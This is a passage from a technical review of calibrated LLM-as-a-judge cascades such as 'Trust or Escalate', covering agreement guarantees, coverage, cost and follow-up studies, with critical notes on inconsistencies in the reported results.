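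This method doesn't identify which individual verdicts to trust, so it can't replace selective evaluation where each verdict matters, such as when choosing training examples. It is also unreliable with weak judges. A judge that guesses at random has q₀ + q₁ = 1, which makes the denominator zero, and for a judge close to random, small errors in q₀ and q₁ produce large errors in the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that a single set of error rates can mislead when a judge is better at evaluating one model's answers than another's. When two models are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead.

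## What did the tests show about agreement, coverage and cost?

Jung and colleagues tested the method on human preferences from TL;DR, Chatbot Arena and Auto-J, a benchmark for LLM judges in which people could also call a tie. They split each dataset at random, set the thresholds on a calibration set, measured agreement and coverage on the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times. The calibration set had 500 cases, or 392 for the smaller Auto-J. The guarantee success rate is the share of runs in which agreement on the accepted test cases reached the target. With δ set to 0.1, it should be around 90% or higher.

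| Dataset | Target agreement | Coverage | Success rate | GPT-4-turbo's share of accepted verdicts | Share of all cases that reached GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 43.5% | 68.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 17.5% | 47.9% |
| Auto-J | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 28.9% | 69.7% |

The last column can be calculated from the coverage and the other judges' shares. Its values are much higher than those in the column before it because every case that ends in abstention also goes through GPT-4-turbo.

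Across all the targets the researchers tried, the worst run fell 1.4 percentage points short of its target. Without abstention, GPT-4-turbo missed all three targets in every run. It agreed with people on about 79% of cases in TL;DR, 78% in Chatbot Arena and 63% in Auto-J, where allowing ties may have made the task harder.

Higher targets reduce coverage, as the results for the full range of targets show:

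| Target agreement | TL;DR coverage | Chatbot Arena coverage | Auto-J coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | not tested | not tested | 87.4% |
| 65% | not tested | not tested | 74.5% |
| 70% | 96.0% | 100% | 60.8% |
| 75% | 86.6% | 99.9% | 49.8% |
| 80% | 77.9% | 79.1% | 42.6% |
| 85% | 67.6% | 63.2% | not tested |
| 90% | 55.7% | 48.1% | not tested |
| 95% | 28.9% | not tested | not tested |

On Chatbot Arena, Mistral-7B could meet the 70% agreement target by itself. It judged every case and agreed with people 73.3% of the time, only about five points less than GPT-4-turbo. Meeting an 80% target, just above GPT-4-turbo's agreement rate when it judges every case, required abstaining on a fifth of the cases, and meeting a 90% target required abstaining on more than half.

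### Comparison with simpler thresholds

Jung and colleagues also tried two shortcuts with GPT-4-turbo as the only judge. One was to set the threshold equal to the target. On Chatbot Arena, this accepted 95.2% of cases but reached the target in only one run out of 1,000. It reached the target in 42.0% of runs on TL;DR and 2.4% on Auto-J.

The second shortcut, taking the lowest threshold that meets the target on the calibration set, succeeded in 47.5% of runs on TL;DR, 54.4% on Chatbot Arena and 56.5% on Auto-J. Its coverage was 57.7%, 60.9% and 42.9%, almost the same as the cascade's. At face value, the cascade raised the success rate from about half to 90% with almost no loss of coverage.

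This comparison is probably not like for like. When Mistral-7B was the only judge, the second shortcut accepted none of the Chatbot Arena cases, yet Mistral-7B settled 15.0% of them in the cascade. The cascade calibrates its first judge on the same cases with a stricter rule, so it can't accept more than the shortcut does if both use the same confidence estimate. The same discrepancy appears on TL;DR (5.6% alone, 15.8% in the cascade) and Auto-J (12.1% and 21.0%). Jung and colleagues don't say which confidence estimate the shortcuts used, but it may have been cruder than Simulated Annotators. If so, part of the cascade's advantage comes from a better confidence estimate and not from the statistical test.

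The average agreement of 86.2% at the 85% target on Chatbot Arena is harder to explain. With the reported coverage, a typical run would accept 316 of the 500 calibration cases: 75 from Mistral-7B, 186 from GPT-3.5-turbo and 55 from GPT-4-turbo. With δ divided among the three judges, the binomial test allows them at most 5, 18 and 3 disagreements, or 26 in total, so agreement on the accepted calibration cases has to be about 92%. Agreement on new cases should average roughly the same, because stopping at the first failure doesn't systematically pick thresholds that did well on the calibration set by chance.

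Average agreement so close to the target, with a range of only 84.3% to 87.3% over 1,000 runs, would require several times as many labels as the paper describes. Jung and colleagues don't explain this discrepancy. Someone who follows the written procedure with 500 labels will probably get higher agreement and lower coverage than the tables show.

### What the cascade costs

The abstract and introduction of *Trust or Escalate* highlight the results on Chatbot Arena with a target of 80% human agreement, where the cheaper models produced 88.1% of the accepted verdicts. At that target, about 30% of all cases still had to go to GPT-4-turbo.

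Jung and colleagues measured cost relative to one GPT-4-turbo pass over every case. Dividing by coverage gives the cost per verdict.

| Setup on Chatbot Arena | Target | Coverage | Total cost | Cost per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo on everything, one prompt | none | 100% | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| Cascade, one simulated annotator | 85% | 60.9% | 0.655 | 1.08 |
| Cascade, five simulated annotators | 85% | 63.2% | 2.849 | 4.51 |
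| Cascade, one simulated annotator | 80% | 77.6% | 0.215 | 0.28 |
| Cascade without GPT-4-turbo | 80% | 68.3% | 0.126 | 0.18 |

At the 85% target, the cheapest version cuts the total bill by about a third but returns 39% fewer verdicts, so each verdict costs slightly more than one from GPT-4-turbo. But the verdicts agree with human judgments more often, 85.2% of the time instead of 77.8%.

The paper claims that the cascade costs 40% less than GPT-4-turbo prompted equally often. If a single GPT-4-turbo pass costs 1, then with five prompts each, the cascade costs 2.849 and GPT-4-turbo costs 5. But prompting GPT-4-turbo five times raised its agreement only from 77.8% to 78.5%, so a user who wants its verdict has little reason to prompt it more than once, and the five-prompt cascade costs nearly three times as much as that single pass. Going from one simulated annotator to five more than quadrupled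 the cascade's cost and added 2.3 points of coverage, so one annotator is the better choice for most budgets.

The figure of 0.215 at the 80% target is doubtful, though it would mean much larger savings. At 77.6% coverage, GPT-4-turbo has to be run on at least the 22.4% of cases that end in abstention, plus the cases it settles, which made up 9.4% of the total in the main experiment at this target. Together these would cost about 0.32, before any calls to GPT-3.5-turbo. The cases that reached GPT-4-turbo may have been shorter than average, but Jung and colleagues don't say so.

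Jung and colleagues note that the cost totals include only calls to OpenAI's models. Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8×7B, the larger Mistral AI model that replaces GPT-4-turbo in the cheapest cascade, therefore count as free, although both need hardware to run.

Human labels can be the largest cost. At one minute per label and $15 an hour, getting one label for each of 500 calibration cases costs $125. If the cascade covers 63.2% of a million pairs, having people label each of the remaining 368,000 once costs about $92,000.

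### Calibrating on some models and testing on others

To test the method on new answering models, Jung and colleagues split Chatbot Arena into two groups of cases with no answering models in common, then calibrated on one and tested on the other. The success rate stayed above 90% at every target for human agreement from 70% to 90%.

Coverage fell from 63.2% to 55.4% at the 85% target and from 48.1% to 31.8% at the 90% target. The cascade therefore gave a third fewer verdicts at the 90% target, though Jung and colleagues call these drops a small degradation.

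The shift was also mild, because both groups came from the same website, with the same kinds of requests and voters, and the researchers divided the models at random. In practice, a developer's new models are usually better than the old ones, and their mistakes may be harder to spot. The result is encouraging for routine model updates, but it is little evidence of how the method would handle a move from general chat to, for example, legal advice.

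### Later tests with open-weight judges

Jin and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer judges at an 85% target, again with 500 calibration cases, δ = 0.1 and 1,000 random splits. One cascade used Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The other used Mistral-7B, Llama3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B. The table gives success rates, with coverage in parentheses.

| Dataset | Llama–Qwen cascade, Simulated Annotators | Llama–Qwen cascade, learned estimator | Mistral–Llama cascade, Simulated Annotators | Mistral–Llama cascade, learned estimator |
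|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 90.8% (34.1%) | 94.8% (38.4%) | 72.8% (52.6%) | 82.1% (54.5%) |
| HH-RLHF | 46.9% (31.0%) | 51.6% (36.9%) | 37.0% (42.5%) | 42.8% (47.2%) |
| Chatbot Arena | 90.2% (51.8%) | 92.7% (56.4%) | 74.0% (84.8%) | 77.9% (85.2%) |
| TL;DR | 73.6% (45.8%) | 79.2% (47.6%) | 59.0% (58.9%) | 64.3% (58.9%) |

The learned estimator is a small neural network that Jin and colleagues train to give higher confidence to verdicts that match the human label. It did better than Simulated Annotators in all eight comparisons, but it reached 90% only in the two where Simulated Annotators already had. It also needs many more prompts, because its inputs are the judge's answers under every possible subset of each annotator's example votes. With five annotators and five votes each, that is 155 prompts per case for each judge, compared with five for Simulated Annotators. Training took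 about 3,000 further examples per dataset.

Jin and colleagues blame the low success rates on confidence that doesn't rise steadily with agreement. That doesn't fully explain them, because the guarantee doesn't depend on a good ranking. A poor ranking could lower the success rate indirectly if the researchers counted runs with no accepted verdicts as failures. But such runs can't account for all the failures of the Mistral–Llama cascade on Chatbot Arena, which succeeded in 74.0% of runs with an average coverage of 84.8%. If it had accepted nothing in the other 26%, its average coverage could not have exceeded 74%.

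Random variation in the test cases can also lower the measured rate. If half the labeled cases are used for calibration, a rough calculation suggests that a correctly calibrated single judge could succeed in as few as 82% of runs, which is still far above 37.0%.

The results for predictive probability on HH-RLHF point to some other problem. The two cascades accepted 58.6% and 72.3% of cases on average, yet missed the target in all 1,000 runs. Random splits make the calibration and test cases alike, so thresholds that are unsafe on one should usually fail on the other. Here they passed calibration in most runs but always failed on the test cases. The researchers may have calibrated on different data or set the thresholds differently from the written procedure, or the code may contain an error.

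The paper's appendix doesn't settle the matter, since it gives neither the size of the test sets nor the list of thresholds. The results also contain a discrepancy for a baseline that Jin and colleagues describe as GPT-4 with a fixed threshold. Its coverage on AlpacaEval is 74.5% in one set of results and 78.3% in the other, although it should not depend on the cascade. Finding the cause would probably require rerunning the experiment, starting from the code that Alexkael posted as *MACR* on GitHub. Until someone does this, the low success rates are weak evidence against the guarantee itself.

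### More than two answers

*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, which shares two authors with the previous paper, extends the method to 5, 10 or 20 candidate answers. The first stage cuts the candidates to a shortlist that, at least 90% of the time, includes the answer people prefer. The second stage picks an answer from the shortlist if its lead over the runner-up clears a calibrated threshold, and otherwise abstains. If the second stage may also fail 10% of the time, the target agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. This target also requires that the shortlist miss the preferred answer no more often when the second stage picks an answer than when it abstains.

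With ten candidates and GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the two-stage method covered 64% to 72% of cases, depending on the dataset. A one-stage version with the same confidence score covered 50% to 58%. A cascade of Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B raised two-stage coverage on TL;DR from 70% to 81%.

The reported success rates were 95% to 97% for the two-stage version and 72% to 79% for the one-stage version, but they contradict other numbers in the same table. On HH-RLHF, the one-stage version averaged 86% agreement with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. More than 90% of runs must therefore have exceeded the 81% target, whatever the shape of the distribution, yet the reported success rate is 79.3%. The gain in coverage may be real, but the table doesn't establish that the one-stage version fails.

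### Factual questions

When a question has a correct answer, a judge may be unsure because it lacks a fact that a search could supply. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), the judge decides whether a single answer is correct. If its confidence is too low, it searches the web, reads the top three results and tries again, whereas Trust or Escalate passes the question to a stronger model. If the judge is still unsure after the search, it abstains.

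The researchers tested four judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters on 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. The average error rate among accepted verdicts stayed at or below the limit in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and dataset. With a 20% error limit, search raised coverage from 7% to 82% when Qwen3-8B judged its own answers on one dataset. With a 5% limit, coverage ranged from 0% to 21%. The thresholds still worked when the researchers repeated the searches for two datasets about three months later and got substantially different pages.

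These average results are less direct evidence for a guarantee than the share of runs that stayed within the limit would be, because an average can stay within the limit while many runs exceed it. The main version also searches many pairs of thresholds and picks the one with the best coverage, but the proof covers only a pair fixed in advance. Badshah and colleagues offer a stricter variant that corrects for the search. Another language model produced the labels by comparing each answer with a reference answer, so the tests did not measure agreement with human preferences.

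### When a cheap first judge doesn't help

A cascade saves money only if the first judge can identify a good share of cases on which it is reliable. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a cascade whose first judge, an open model called CLM, had to reach 97% accuracy on the calibration cases it kept. On three benchmarks, CLM passed 92.3% to 100% of cases to the stronger judge, so the cascade was effectively just the stronger judge.

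Different judges can also make the same mistakes. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites a comparison in which three low-priced judges repeated nearly all the most confident errors of a judge called JEV. Putting JEV first in a cascade saved money but barely improved on the best single judge.

Neither paper tests the procedure from *Trust or Escalate*, and it appears that no one has published a test of it with a frontier model from 2026. If stronger judges agree with people more often, they should allow higher coverage at a given target rate of human agreement, but how much higher is unknown.
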